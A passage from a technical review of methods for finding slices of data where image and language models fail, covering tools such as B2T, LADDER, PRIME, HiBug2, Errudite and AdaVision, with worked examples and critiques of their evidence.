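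This last rule compares the beach with other concepts in turtle pictures, not with beaches in pictures of other classes. A concept that is strong in every class could therefore count as a bias, even though it would not help a model tell the classes apart. The alignment score also depends on CLIP, which may itself associate turtles with beaches.

ConceptScope nevertheless found known biases well. Its precision-at-10 was 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA and 73% to 74% on the three versions of NICO++, where FACTS scored 55% to 61%. But the design of NICO++ helps both methods. For instance, ConceptScope can find birds on water by searching the bird images for the water concept it identified as a bias for boats.

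Choi and Lim point out that a search for errors cannot reveal that a model relies on beaches to recognize turtles if the test set contains no turtles away from beaches. A search of the training data can at least reveal that turtles appear mostly on beaches, although, as with FACTS, a given model may not rely on that correlation.

To see how such imbalances affect models, Choi and Lim sorted ImageNet test images by whether their target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than the training average, and measured the accuracy of 34 models on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target concept was, lower again when only the bias concept was, and lowest when both were weak. This suggests that the models benefited from the usual context but depended more on the object, though pictures without the usual context may be harder for other reasons.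 The test also needs images of the rare cases, so someone who has none would have to collect them to find out whether a particular model fails.

### Single objects instead of whole images

A detector may miss one of twenty cars in a street photograph because it is behind a tree. Methods that score whole images would count the photograph as an error. If a detector had a 95% chance of finding each car, independently of the others, it would make at least one mistake in 64% of photographs with twenty cars. Crowded streets would then look like a weakness even if the detector found each car there as reliably as anywhere else.

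*GH-ESD* treats each object, or each region where the detector made a mistake, as a separate example. A slice starts as a sentence, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Language models propose these sentences from general knowledge and from descriptions of the dataset. A vision-language model then estimates the probability that the sentence applies to each marked object. The method keeps the sentence if errors become more common as this probability rises.

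In its basic form, the test sorts the objects by probability, fits a line to the errors in each of many overlapping windows, and uses the steepest slope. One steep window is enough to pass, so passing doesn't show that errors increase steadily across the whole range. A stricter version based on rank correlation performed about equally well, with an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77 for the basic version.

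For the sentence "faces partially hidden by objects", precision-at-10 was 0.80 when the method evaluated individual faces and 0.60 when it evaluated whole images. On the detection benchmark where *GH-ESD* scored 0.73, HiBug2 scored 0.63. Sentences can also express relations that a list of attributes cannot. For example, the list "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" does not show whether the bicycle or the person is in front. A language model classified 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 attribute combinations as related to a true slice, compared with 74% of *GH-ESD*'s 102 sentences.

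The benchmark is cleaner than real data. Three researchers defined its slices after studying the errors of several models, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the slices. The team then replaced every prediction outside the slices with the correct answer, so the benchmark tests methods without the scattered, unrelated errors that a real detector would make.

### How much the representation decides

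How a method groups examples can matter as much as the embedding it starts from. Failure directions, Domino and ConceptScope all build on CLIP, yet their scores on the most strongly correlated version of NICO++ range from 0.19 to 0.74, a difference that the embedding alone cannot explain. Yu and colleagues also replaced their CLIP model with a network trained on ImageNet labels, and still found a slice of blond people with low accuracy (33%) and higher compactness than Domino's.

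The representation still limits what any method can find. ConceptScope's features predicted objects with an F1 score of 0.83, but textures with only 0.57 and emotions with only 0.55, so it would probably be less reliable at finding errors on angry faces than errors on a particular object. The size of the image region being represented also matters. A patch can capture a beach but not a person's gender, and an embedding of a whole street may contain little information about one hidden bicycle.

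To find the collapsed lungs without a drain, a bottleneck model would need "drain" in its list of concepts, and an embedding would need to encode a thin tube in a large image. A developer who doesn't know what the weakness looks like can't check either condition, so it is worth trying methods that represent the data in different ways.

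## How do vision-language models put errors into words?

Most of the methods described so far form a group first and then look for words to describe it. Domino, for instance, clusters the images and then picks the best-matching phrase from a list. Bias-to-Text (B2T) instead captions each image that a classifier got wrong and looks for words that recur in the captions. PRIME and HiBug2 tag every image, including those the classifier got right, and search for combinations of tags with a high error rate.

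The order matters because the images in a cluster may share nothing that a person could name. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), who developed *PRIME*, measured distances in CLIP's embedding between CelebA portraits, which come with 40 recorded attributes. Two portraits that shared at least five attributes were further apart than two random portraits 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the attributes made no difference. A cluster in this space can therefore group people who have little in common, and a phrase chosen to fit their average may fit few of them.

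A method that starts from words groups examples that share those words. But it can only find slices based on features that the describing model detects, and that model's mistakes carry over into the result.

### Captioning the errors

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced B2T in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. B2T takes one class at a time and collects the validation images that the classifier got wrong. A captioning model, ClipCap, generates a sentence about each image, and a keyword extractor then returns up to 20 common terms of one to three words from these captions.

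Many of these terms describe the whole class. Captions of misclassified waterbirds contain "bird" and "species", but so would captions of the others. B2T therefore gives each keyword $a$ a *CLIP score*:

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}).$$

Here sim is the average cosine similarity in CLIP's embedding between the keyword and a set of images, and the two sets are the misclassified and the correctly classified images of the class. If "forest" has an average similarity of 0.24 to the misclassified waterbirds and 0.21 to the others, it scores 0.03, while "bird" might score 0. (The published scores must be on a larger scale, since some exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosine similarities.)

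The best-known example concerns ants in ImageNet. The classifier was CLIP itself, which sorted photographs by comparing them with the names of the classes and recognised only 30.0% of the ants. B2T returned these keywords, among others:

| Keyword | CLIP score | Accuracy on matching images |
|---|---|---|
| flowers | 1.08 | 14.7% |
| bee | 0.99 | 12.9% |
| tree | 0.86 | 19.1% |
| beetle | 0.58 | 30.4% |
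| black | 0.10 | 18.1% |

The classifier tended to label ants near flowers as bees. Kim and colleagues conclude that it associates flowers with bees more than with ants, which is plausible.

The keyword "bee" is harder to interpret because these photographs are labelled "ant", so either the labels or the captions are wrong. B2T exposed wrong labels elsewhere in ImageNet, where some photographs labelled "fly" show bees. But ClipCap generates its captions from CLIP embeddings, so it may have made the same mistake as the classifier.

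B2T did well on known biases. A classifier recognised 86.0% of blond people in CelebA, but only 38.2% of those matching the keyword "man". Accuracy on landbirds in Waterbirds was 89.9% overall, but 44.4% on those matching "ocean". B2T also picked out "illustration" when the test images included drawings, and "snow falling" when they included artificial snow.

A keyword can be useful even when it is false. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from countries with different incomes, the top keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave". One photograph came from a home in Tanzania with an income of $32 a month. ClipCap captioned it "the cave is full of surprises", and the classifier labelled it a poncho. Someone who looks at the pictures can work out that wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark rooms.

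The CLIP score is a weaker check than it first appears. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds that match each keyword. But they calculated both from the same CLIP similarities, so the two are almost bound to correlate. Individual keywords can also depart from the trend. "Forest" scored higher than "branch" (2.12 against 1.20), yet the classifier was right about 61.5% of the forest birds and 35.7% of the branch birds. A developer should therefore look at both the score and the accuracy for each keyword.

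Comparisons of B2T with Domino also give conflicting results. Kim and colleagues found that B2T's keywords identified the known groups in CelebA and Waterbirds much better than Domino's slices did. They limited Domino to two slices per class and tailored B2T's prompts to each dataset, which may account for part of the gap. When Marani and colleagues compared the two methods, precision-at-10 on Waterbirds was 92% for B2T and 90% for Domino, but on CelebA it was 64% for B2T and 87% for Domino. They did not run B2T on NICO++, where each class has several spurious attributes, because B2T's keywords reflect only the dominant one.

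### Describing what the errors lack

A caption describes what is in an image, so captions of images in which a model missed a collapsed lung would rarely mention the absence of a chest drain. LADDER, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, avoids this problem by describing what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack.

It starts from the classifier's own representation of each image, $\Phi(x)$, and learns a mapping $\pi$ from there into an embedding shared with text. For one class, it then takes the difference between two averages:

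$$\Delta = \text{mean}_{\text{correct}}\, \pi(\Phi(x)) - \text{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\, \pi(\Phi(x)).$$

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, one for tubes and one for blur. If the correctly classified X-rays average (0.8, 0.3) and the missed ones average (0.2, 0.4), the difference is (0.6, −0.1). A sentence about a tube, embedded at (1, 0), scores 0.6, and one about blur, embedded at (0, 1), scores −0.1.

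LADDER retrieves the highest-scoring sentences from a collection of texts, taking 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images. The texts were automatic captions for photographs and radiologists' reports for X-rays. For collapsed lungs, several of the top sentences mentioned chest tubes. For waterbirds, they described seagulls on docks and ducks in the ocean.

A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads these sentences without seeing any images. It proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes several sentences describing each one in different contexts. For each attribute, LADDER averages the embeddings of its sentences and measures how closely each image matches the average. Images whose match falls below a threshold form a candidate slice, such as "collapsed lungs without a tube". Ghosh and colleagues count it as an error slice if its error rate is at least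 10% above that of the whole class.

According to LADDER's grouping, a chest X-ray classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs with a tube and 31% of those without. A bird classifier recognised 97.3% of flying waterbirds and 68.6% of other waterbirds. For medical images, LADDER's precision-at-10 was about 50% better than that of Domino and FACTS.

The 31% probably exaggerates the weakness. In the same paper, an ordinarily trained network of the same design was 60.3% accurate on patients without tubes when the researchers used group labels to identify them. LADDER infers whether an X-ray shows a tube from the same representation that the classifier uses to make its prediction. If that representation mixes up tubes and collapsed lungs, LADDER will tend to label a collapsed lung that the classifier misses as "tubeless", whether or not there is a tube. LADDER found the right attribute, but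 researchers should measure its effect with separate labels.

The language model can also work from records instead of captions. For a collection of mammograms, Ghosh and colleagues gave it each patient's data and the technical settings stored with the image. It suggested age, and grouping patients by recorded age showed a gap of 19.5 percentage points in accuracy between those aged 70 or over and the rest. It also suggested a setting that determines whether low pixel values appear black or white, where the gap was 10 points. No caption would have mentioned that setting, and both groupings used recorded values rather than a model's judgement.

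### Tagging every image first

B2T's keywords describe one attribute at a time, but a classifier may fail only when several occur together. PRIME searches for such combinations. A tagging model called RAM labels each image with words such as "grass", "zoo" or "hang", and PRIME discards the rare tags, which leaves about 100 per class. It then tries every combination of up to four tags and keeps those that meet three conditions:

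- Enough images have all the tags, for example 30.
- Accuracy on these images is well below the accuracy for the class, for example by 30 percentage points.
- Every tag is necessary. Removing any one of them must raise accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three tags and 2.5 for four.

For a class of apes, PRIME found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 86.23% overall to 41.88% when the tags "hang", "branch" and "black" all applied. Rezaei and colleagues repeated the measurement on images that they had not used in the search:

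| Tags | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| black | 73.21% |
| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |

Repeating it was important because 100 tags give about 4.1 million combinations of up to four, and searching that many is likely to turn up some groups that look bad only by chance. The ape result was almost the same when repeated.

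The tags do not show which object in an image they describe. One of PRIME's slices contains images of foxes tagged "zoo" and "white", where accuracy was 35.29%, compared with 81.96% for all foxes. "White" may describe the fox or something else in the picture. Rezaei and colleagues therefore leave the tags as a list, and use a language model to turn them into a sentence only when generating test images.

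*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a more structured vocabulary. A GPT model first compares pairs of images from the dataset and proposes attributes that could make the task difficult, such as features that blur the boundary between two similar classes. These attributes describe the main object, the background or the whole image. Each has a fixed list of tags, so every image gets a value for, say, "background clutter" or "image sharpness". This avoids a problem with the earlier HiBug, whose tags for "wheel" sometimes gave its shape and sometimes its colour.

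With 20 attributes and four tags for each, there are 72,960 possible slices defined by three tags and about 1.24 million defined by four. To avoid checking them all, HiBug2 starts with single tags, adds one tag at a time, and drops any slice with fewer than ten images. It can then skip every narrower version of that slice, because adding a tag never makes a slice larger. If only eight photographs are foggy, for example, it can skip all 2,736 three-tag combinations that include fog and all 62,016 four-tag combinations. It cannot drop slices just because the model is accurate on them, since a detector might do well at night overall but badly on people in dark clothes at night.

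HiBug2 also forms slices with more tags only by joining surviving slices that differ in a single attribute. It can join "night, dark clothes" with "night, lying down" to form "night, dark clothes, lying down", but not if "night, dark clothes" was dropped for having too few images. With three attributes, this search was about 115 times faster than trying every combination, and with four it was 510 times faster. HiBug2 then removes any slice on which the model does better than on one of the broader slices that contain it, since the extra tag does not help to explain the errors.

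Even so, the output can be overwhelming. HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices for one classifier on photographs of five kinds of bear, including white teddy bears that the classifier confused with polar bears. It found 11,357 for a small model that estimates people's poses. A slice could contain as few as ten images, and it qualified if the model's performance on it was 0.2 below the model's average. For a classifier with 78% accuracy, roughly one in twenty random groups of ten images would also qualify.

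Named attributes can help find weaknesses outside the available data. HiBug2 takes a known error slice, replaces one tag with the most similar tag for the same attribute, and predicts that the model will also fail on the resulting slice. In tests on new images, performance on these predicted slices was below average by 7.6% for classification, 34.5% for pose estimation and 64.6% for object detection.

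### What the describer cannot see

All these methods depend on a second model, the describer, which either supplies captions or tags, or matches images with text. If the describer cannot recognise what sets the errors apart, the method will miss the weakness or give it the wrong name. When Kim and colleagues tried B2T on chest X-rays, the captioning model, ClipCap, produced captions such as "broken nose".

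Training the model that describes the images on the right kind of data helps, but may not be enough. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced radiologists' reports with text from two models made for chest X-rays, LADDER did worse. On ordinary photographs, it did about as well with text from a general vision-language model as with the usual captions.

Vision-language models have blind spots on ordinary photographs too. They often make mistakes about counting, spatial relations and viewpoint, as Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*. So if a classifier fails on cars seen from above, the captions might not mention the viewpoint.

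Using several captioning models can partly make up for what a single one misses. Kim and colleagues tried five, and all of them produced "man" for blond people, "forest" for waterbirds and "beach" for landbirds. Only ClipCap produced "lake", and it missed "ocean", which three of the others found. Strong biases thus seem to appear fairly consistently across captioners, while finer details depend on which one is used. But agreement is weaker evidence if the captioners were trained on similar data, since they may share the same gaps.

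### What the describer adds

Vision-language models also differ in how they describe the same image. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), four models captioned the same images with the same prompt, and a classifier identified which model had written a caption with an accuracy of 99.53%. Claude's captions often mentioned lighting, for example, and Gemini's mentioned perspective. A developer who switched captioning models could get different keywords for the same errors.

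Some habits of captioning models are social biases. *Hide and Seek* (2026) compared the captions ten models wrote when an object was visible with those they wrote when it was hidden. A visible tie made nine models more likely to use male words, and a visible cake made seven more likely to use female words. If a classifier failed on people in ties, B2T might therefore report "man". Its CLIP score might not reveal the mistake, because CLIP has related biases. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a caption fits an image, can reward gendered language even when it is inappropriate.

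Chen and colleagues reply that occasional tagging mistakes hardly change the average performance of a slice. This is true of random mistakes, but not of mistakes that coincide with the classifier's errors. Suppose a tagger calls people's clothes black whenever a photograph is underexposed. If the classifier fails on underexposed photographs, the slice "black clothes" will have a high error rate even if the colour of the clothes doesn't affect the classifier.

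*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) audits vision-language models that search for images. A search for "person" has no correct ranking, so there are no errors to caption. SPELUNKA instead captions a whole collection of pictures of people, extracts the objects and descriptions mentioned, and merges synonyms. It then checks which of these terms are more common among the top-ranked pictures than in the whole collection.

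Suppose the captioner mentions a given item in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that do not. On average, the measured difference is then

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

If 20% of all pictures and 50% of the top-ranked ones show a tie, the true difference is 30 percentage points. A captioner with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ would report ties in 20% and 35%, a difference of 15 points. The captioner underestimates the difference but gets its direction right, as any captioner will on average if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

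The proof assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the whole collection. This assumption fails if the captioner detects ties more readily on men and the search model ranks pictures of men higher. The captioner would then report ties more often among the top pictures even if ties were no more common there. The same problem would affect B2T's comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified images, especially when the describer is closely related to the classifier, as in the ant example.

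The guarantee is also loose for small samples. With 100 top-ranked pictures out of 2,000, it covers only measured differences above about 15 points at 95% confidence. Parent and colleagues report many smaller differences and rely on repeated resampling of the data for those.

Their tests are nevertheless encouraging. They turned half of a set of television photographs grey and searched for "expensive". SPELUNKA identified black-and-white pictures as the most under-represented, and none of the top 20 results were grey. On FairFace, a search for "person" with the model AIMv2 favoured Asian women by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. The team could check 15 of the associations it found in various models on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction there, which is good evidence that the associations come from the models rather than from one dataset. Still,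 a frequent association is not an error, and SPELUNKA does not assess whether it is harmful.

### When the words fit but do not explain

Even an accurate description of a group may be unrelated to the model's errors. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *What could go wrong?*. They took a model trained on clear daylight scenes to label every pixel of a street picture, and ran it on pictures taken at night and in bad weather. They grouped the pictures on which the model was least confident and selected sentences to describe each group. They counted a sentence as an explanation only if the model performed clearly below average across all the pictures that the sentence fitted.

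Several selected sentences mentioned fog or rain. They described the pictures correctly, but the model did not do badly enough on foggy and rainy pictures in general for these sentences to count as explanations. It did do badly enough on dark pictures. On another set of street scenes, most of the sentences that best fitted the groups did not explain the errors.

One remedy is to compare each difficult group with the most similar easy group and keep only the sentences that distinguish the difficult one, much as B2T compares images the model gets wrong with images it gets right. This often helped, but on the night and bad-weather pictures it removed "taken at night" because the nearest easy groups also contained night scenes. The model could handle some night pictures, but night still lowered its performance overall.

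ViG-Bias, Marani and colleagues' method, tries to restrict the description to what the classifier used. It produces a heat map that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction, and hides the parts below a threshold. Domino, FACTS or B2T then runs on the masked images. In CelebA pictures that go against the correlation between gender and hair colour, the heat maps overlapped more with the face than with the hair, as one would expect from a classifier that relies on gender. The table shows precision-at-10 without and with masking.

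| Dataset | Domino | B2T | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90% → 92% | 92% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| CelebA | 87% → 90% | 64% → 70% | 100% → 100% |
| NICO++, 75% | 24% → 25% | – | 55% → 60% |
| NICO++, 90% | 24% → 24% | – | 60.8% → 66.7% |
| NICO++, 95% | 24% → 25.4% | – | 61% → 65% |

The gains are modest but consistent. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that masking cannot help with properties of the whole image, such as noise or the type of scanner. When a model misses a collapsed lung in an image without a drain, a heat map also cannot highlight the missing drain.

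Konforti and colleagues describe errors using concepts that the classifier itself uses, so they need no separate describer, but their method requires a bottleneck model. Rezaei and colleagues tested PRIME's descriptions by generating new images from them. In their examples, the classifier did much worse on 50 images generated from the description of a difficult group than on 50 generated from the description of an easy group. This shows that the description is enough to produce failures, although the image generator may add features that the description does not mention.

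The most direct test is to change one thing in a real image, as *Hide and Seek* does with captioning models. In the ant example, one would hide the flowers and check whether the classifier still predicts a bee.

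## What do people contribute when they work with these tools?

Hiding the flowers in a picture of an ant can test whether they affect the model's prediction, but a person must first suspect that they do. With Spotlight and Domino, people interpret groups that an algorithm has already found. Other tools involve people earlier, to propose explanations, judge which features a model should use, steer a search for failures, or label a few examples that an algorithm selects.

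### Asking the questions

Researchers who study a model's errors often read a small sample and sort it by apparent cause. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten papers that did this and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Their tool, also called Errudite, has a query language for text models that lets users search by the question, the passage, the correct answer and the model's answer, and by properties of each, such as length or whether it names a person. A query returns every matching example, including those the model got right.

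Their main example is BiDAF, a model that answers questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by selecting a piece of the text. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF gave the name of the man who arranged the 1996 version. Four of the ten experts in the user study suspected that the model is easily distracted by other names, dates or numbers of the same type as the answer. A query found 192 errors that fit this description, or 5.7% of all errors, which seems to support them. The picture changes once correct answers are included:

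| Questions | Answered exactly right |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The answer is a name, date, number or similar | 80% |
| The passage also contains others of the same type | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of the right type | 88% |

Accuracy hardly falls when there are possible distractors. But the 80% includes those questions, so the gap between passages with and without distractors is larger than one point, and could be much larger if most passages have them. The 88% is weak evidence either way, because a correct answer always has the right type, so the last condition removes only wrong answers and is bound to raise accuracy.

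Errudite can also rewrite every example in a group. When Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen text with "#" in all 192 cases, BiDAF switched to the correct answer in 91. In 56 it chose another wrong answer, almost always of the same type, and in 45 it still chose the same piece of text, despite the meaningless symbol. Distractors therefore seem to cause many of these errors, even if they do not reliably predict which questions the model will get wrong. A few participants worried that such edits could have side effects.

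Writing a query also forces people to say exactly what they mean. The participants tried to reproduce a group that BiDAF's original paper described as answers with "imprecise" boundaries. On average, they rated the accuracy of their versions at 4.8 out of 5, yet those versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One person allowed up to two extra or missing words on each side, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer. Writing the definitions as queries makes this disagreement visible, although it doesn't determine which definition is better.

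Users have less to do in SliceTeller because they start from a list of slices. *SliceTeller* (Zhang, Ono and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the tool on a model that detects grey hair in CelebA portraits. The screen shows each slice's attributes, size and accuracy, with the least accurate first. Users can open a slice to see its images, compare two models on it, and see an estimate of how favouring it in training would affect the other slices. Users mainly contribute by deciding which weaknesses matter for the product. *Visual Analytics for Domain-Specific Knowledge Exploration and Exploitation* (Zhang, 2023) also applies the tool to fire detection and to ultrasonic sensors for cars.

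According to *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the slices come from DivExplorer, an algorithm that searches combinations of recorded attributes. *AttributionScanner* (2024) points out that recording those attributes takes considerable work and money. A weakness that depends on an unrecorded attribute will not appear among the slices.

### Judging whether a feature is relevant

People can also examine what a model relies on without starting from its errors. The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. In a common ImageNet network there are 2,048 features, far too many to inspect for every class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the features but fit a new last layer, adding this penalty to the usual loss:

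$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2 + \alpha\sum_j \lvert\beta_j\rvert\right].$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the penalty's two terms. The second term pushes many weights to exactly 0, which left 20 to 30 features per class and lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74.0% to 72.2%.

To test whether the smaller layer is easier to understand, the team showed people five of the features used for a class, without naming the class, and asked which of three images the model would match most strongly to that class. People answered correctly 63% of the time with the smaller layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

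Other participants judged whether a feature was relevant by looking at images from two classes that strongly activated it. They said what the images had in common and whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. Using two classes helps because images of a single class share many things besides the feature. For example, participants identified a chain-link fence, which the model associated with baseball players, as part of the surroundings. When the team added fences to other pictures, the model labelled those pictures as baseball players.

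Wong and colleagues used the same approach to examine a language model that detects toxic comments. Its developers had trained it to stop treating words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, but Wong and colleagues found that it now treated them as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly called toxic changed its answer 74.4% of the time with the new last layer and 62.2% of the time with the original, so the refitting did not fully explain the weakness.

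Asking people about every image would be expensive, so Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, extend each judgement to many images. They take features from a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs, because people find such features easier to recognise. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, pick the five features that contribute most to the class score, measured by average activation times weight.
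2. For each feature, show five workers the five images that activate it most, with heat maps of where it responds.
3. Label the feature spurious if most workers say it belongs to the background or a separate object, and core if most say it belongs to the main object.
4. Apply that label to the 65 training images of the class that activate the feature most, and use the heat maps to mark the relevant areas.

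The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious. This produced a set of 52,521 images with marked areas. As a check, new workers compared the five strongest and five weakest of the 65 images for each spurious feature. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said that both groups showed the same thing. This is good evidence that the judgements hold across each set of images, though the check covered only the two ends of each set and only the spurious features.

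Developers can use the marked areas to test other models. An ordinary network recognised 95.4% of the selected drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to the area of any one spurious feature, such as water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, whereas noise on a core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. A search for errors would find little wrong with this network, because it classifies almost all the drakes correctly. However, heat maps are poor at showing attributes without a clear location, and Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss a reliance on gender or race.

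### Steering a search for failures

A person who suspects that a model fails on snow-covered stop signs may have no pictures of them in the test set. AdaVision, the tool that Gao and colleagues compared with Domino, searches five billion web images for some.

In AdaVision, the user types a phrase such as "stop sign". The tool embeds the phrase with CLIP, retrieves the closest images and runs the model on them. The user then labels a few of the images as passed, failed or off-topic, starting with the failures.

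For the next batch, AdaVision picks up to three of the labelled images. The chance of picking image $j$ is proportional to

$$1 - y_j s_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and $s_j$ is the model's confidence in its answer. Suppose the model failed on two images with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and passed on a third with 0.8. Their scores are 1.9, 1.6 and 0.2, so the first draw picks them with probabilities of 51%, 43% and 5%. AdaVision mixes the embeddings of the chosen images, blends the result with the embedding of "stop sign" in a random proportion, and retrieves the images closest to this new point. If the failures so far involve snow, the new batch will probably contain more of it.

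Two small classifiers, retrained after each round, put likely failures at the top of the new batch and likely off-topic images at the bottom. The user corrects the classifiers' guesses and can rewrite the description, for example to "stop sign covered in snow". When a topic stops yielding failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests others, based on prompts such as "List some conditions a stop sign could be in that would make it hard to see" and on earlier descriptions that led to many failures. The user chooses which suggestions to pursue.

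Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken at least one graduate course in a relevant field. Each participant looked for weaknesses in an image classifier, a commercial object detector or a captioning model. Each also used a simpler version that retrieved images by description alone, without adapting to failures, predicting labels or suggesting topics. Each round lasted 15 to 20 minutes and used a different category, in random order. A topic counted as a bug once the user had found 8 failures for the detector or 10 for the other models.

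| | Simpler version | AdaVision |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one bug | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Found two or more | 1 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Average difficulty (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 3.05 |

People also found nearly twice as many individual failures with AdaVision. A person did the testing in both conditions, so the study measures the value of the adaptive search, not what people add to an automatic method. Because the study defined a bug by its number of failures, and AdaVision is designed to collect failures, a topic could count as a bug even if the model handled most pictures of that kind.

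The comparison with Domino addresses both problems. The team tested each AdaVision topic, like each Domino description, on new images retrieved by the description alone. The classifier ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of the images for AdaVision's topics, more than three times the rate for Domino. The topics also transferred to ResNet-50, a weaker classifier that the users had not tested, which failed on 56.9%. But AdaVision had other advantages besides its human users. They could search billions of images, while Domino had only ImageNet's small validation set, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six categories.

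### Labelling a few chosen examples

Sometimes a developer sees one odd failure and wants to know whether it is part of a pattern. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes asking GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north. GPT-5 answered "Montreal", perhaps because Montreal is colder. An algorithm could then propose a similar case, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, which GPT-5 also got wrong. A person confirms that the two errors belong together, and the algorithm uses that judgment to choose the next case for the person to judge.

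The procedure trains a small classifier to predict whether an example belongs to the slice. The person then labels the examples on which the classifier is least certain. For example, if the classifier gives three comments probabilities of 0.95, 0.52 and 0.10, the person labels the second, because labels for the other two would probably improve the classifier less.

The experiment used online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, represented by the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1. One slice was the comments with the reaction "disagree". A small neural network identified comments in this slice with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels using features from a sparse autoencoder, and 81.0% with 3,500 labels using the raw activations. Requesting labels for uncertain cases worked better than choosing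 comments at random or for their variety.

Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, even with the simpler classifier. Slices defined by people's reactions, such as comments they disagree with, were harder, probably because those comments have fewer words in common.

These results are a best case for human labour because the answers came from labels already in the dataset, so nobody hesitated or changed their mind about what the slice was. Accuracy can also be misleading for a small slice. If 15% of comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 85%. Even after recognising a slice, a developer would have to measure separately whether a toxicity model fails on it.

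### Compared with automatic search

Human work can take quite different forms, and so can the gaps it leaves.

| Tool | Human work | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errudite | 90-minute sessions with experts | Those that nobody suspects or can express as a query |
| SliceTeller | Recording attributes, then reviewing slices | Those that depend on unrecorded attributes |
| Salient ImageNet | 5,800 judgements of 1,160 features | Those without a clear location in the image |
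| AdaVision | 15 to 20 minutes per category | Those in specialised data, such as medical images |
| Active slice discovery | 250 labels for one slice | Those of which nobody has an example |

Automatic methods save people the work of searching for groups, but people sometimes still have to interpret the results. The advantage of these methods is clearer when a system changes often. For example, *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups the test tasks of a coding agent and, after each change to the agent, ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse at them. Teams can also reuse some human work, by running a saved Errudite query on a new model or testing the model on the areas marked in Salient ImageNet.

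People can add knowledge that the data do not contain. Yan and colleagues asked six specialists in driver assistance to try VISLIX, which clusters a detector's errors and uses language models to explain them. One specialist noticed a dense group of errors that the algorithm had not marked as a slice, and found that it showed people with horses. The same specialist saw that some apparent false alarms at an airport were real cars that the annotators had missed. The knowledge needed depends on the task. Crowd workers can tell that water is not part of a duck, but seeing why a chest drain matters in an X-ray takes medical training.

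People's knowledge also gives them expectations, which a tool can make too easy to confirm. Another specialist wondered whether snow affected the car detector and searched for a snowy scene by typing a description. The resulting slice had a precision of 0.38 (the share of detections that were real cars) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of real cars detected), compared with about 0.80 and 0.78 overall. The specialist concluded that snow can harm performance, which may well be true. But the search covered only errors, and VISLIX then added correct detections only if they closely resembled those errors. The slice held 8 missed cars, 5 false alarms and, judging by the precision and recall, 3 correct detections. It could have left out snowy pictures that the detector handled easily, so a search for almost any kind of scene might have given a similar result.

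Errudite retrieves correct answers along with the errors so that users don't simply confirm a hunch. Automatic methods don't start from a user's hunch, but the people who interpret the resulting slices may have hunches of their own. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment suggesting that the explanations people give can be inconsistent or biased.

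## How can one tell whether a discovered slice is a real weakness?

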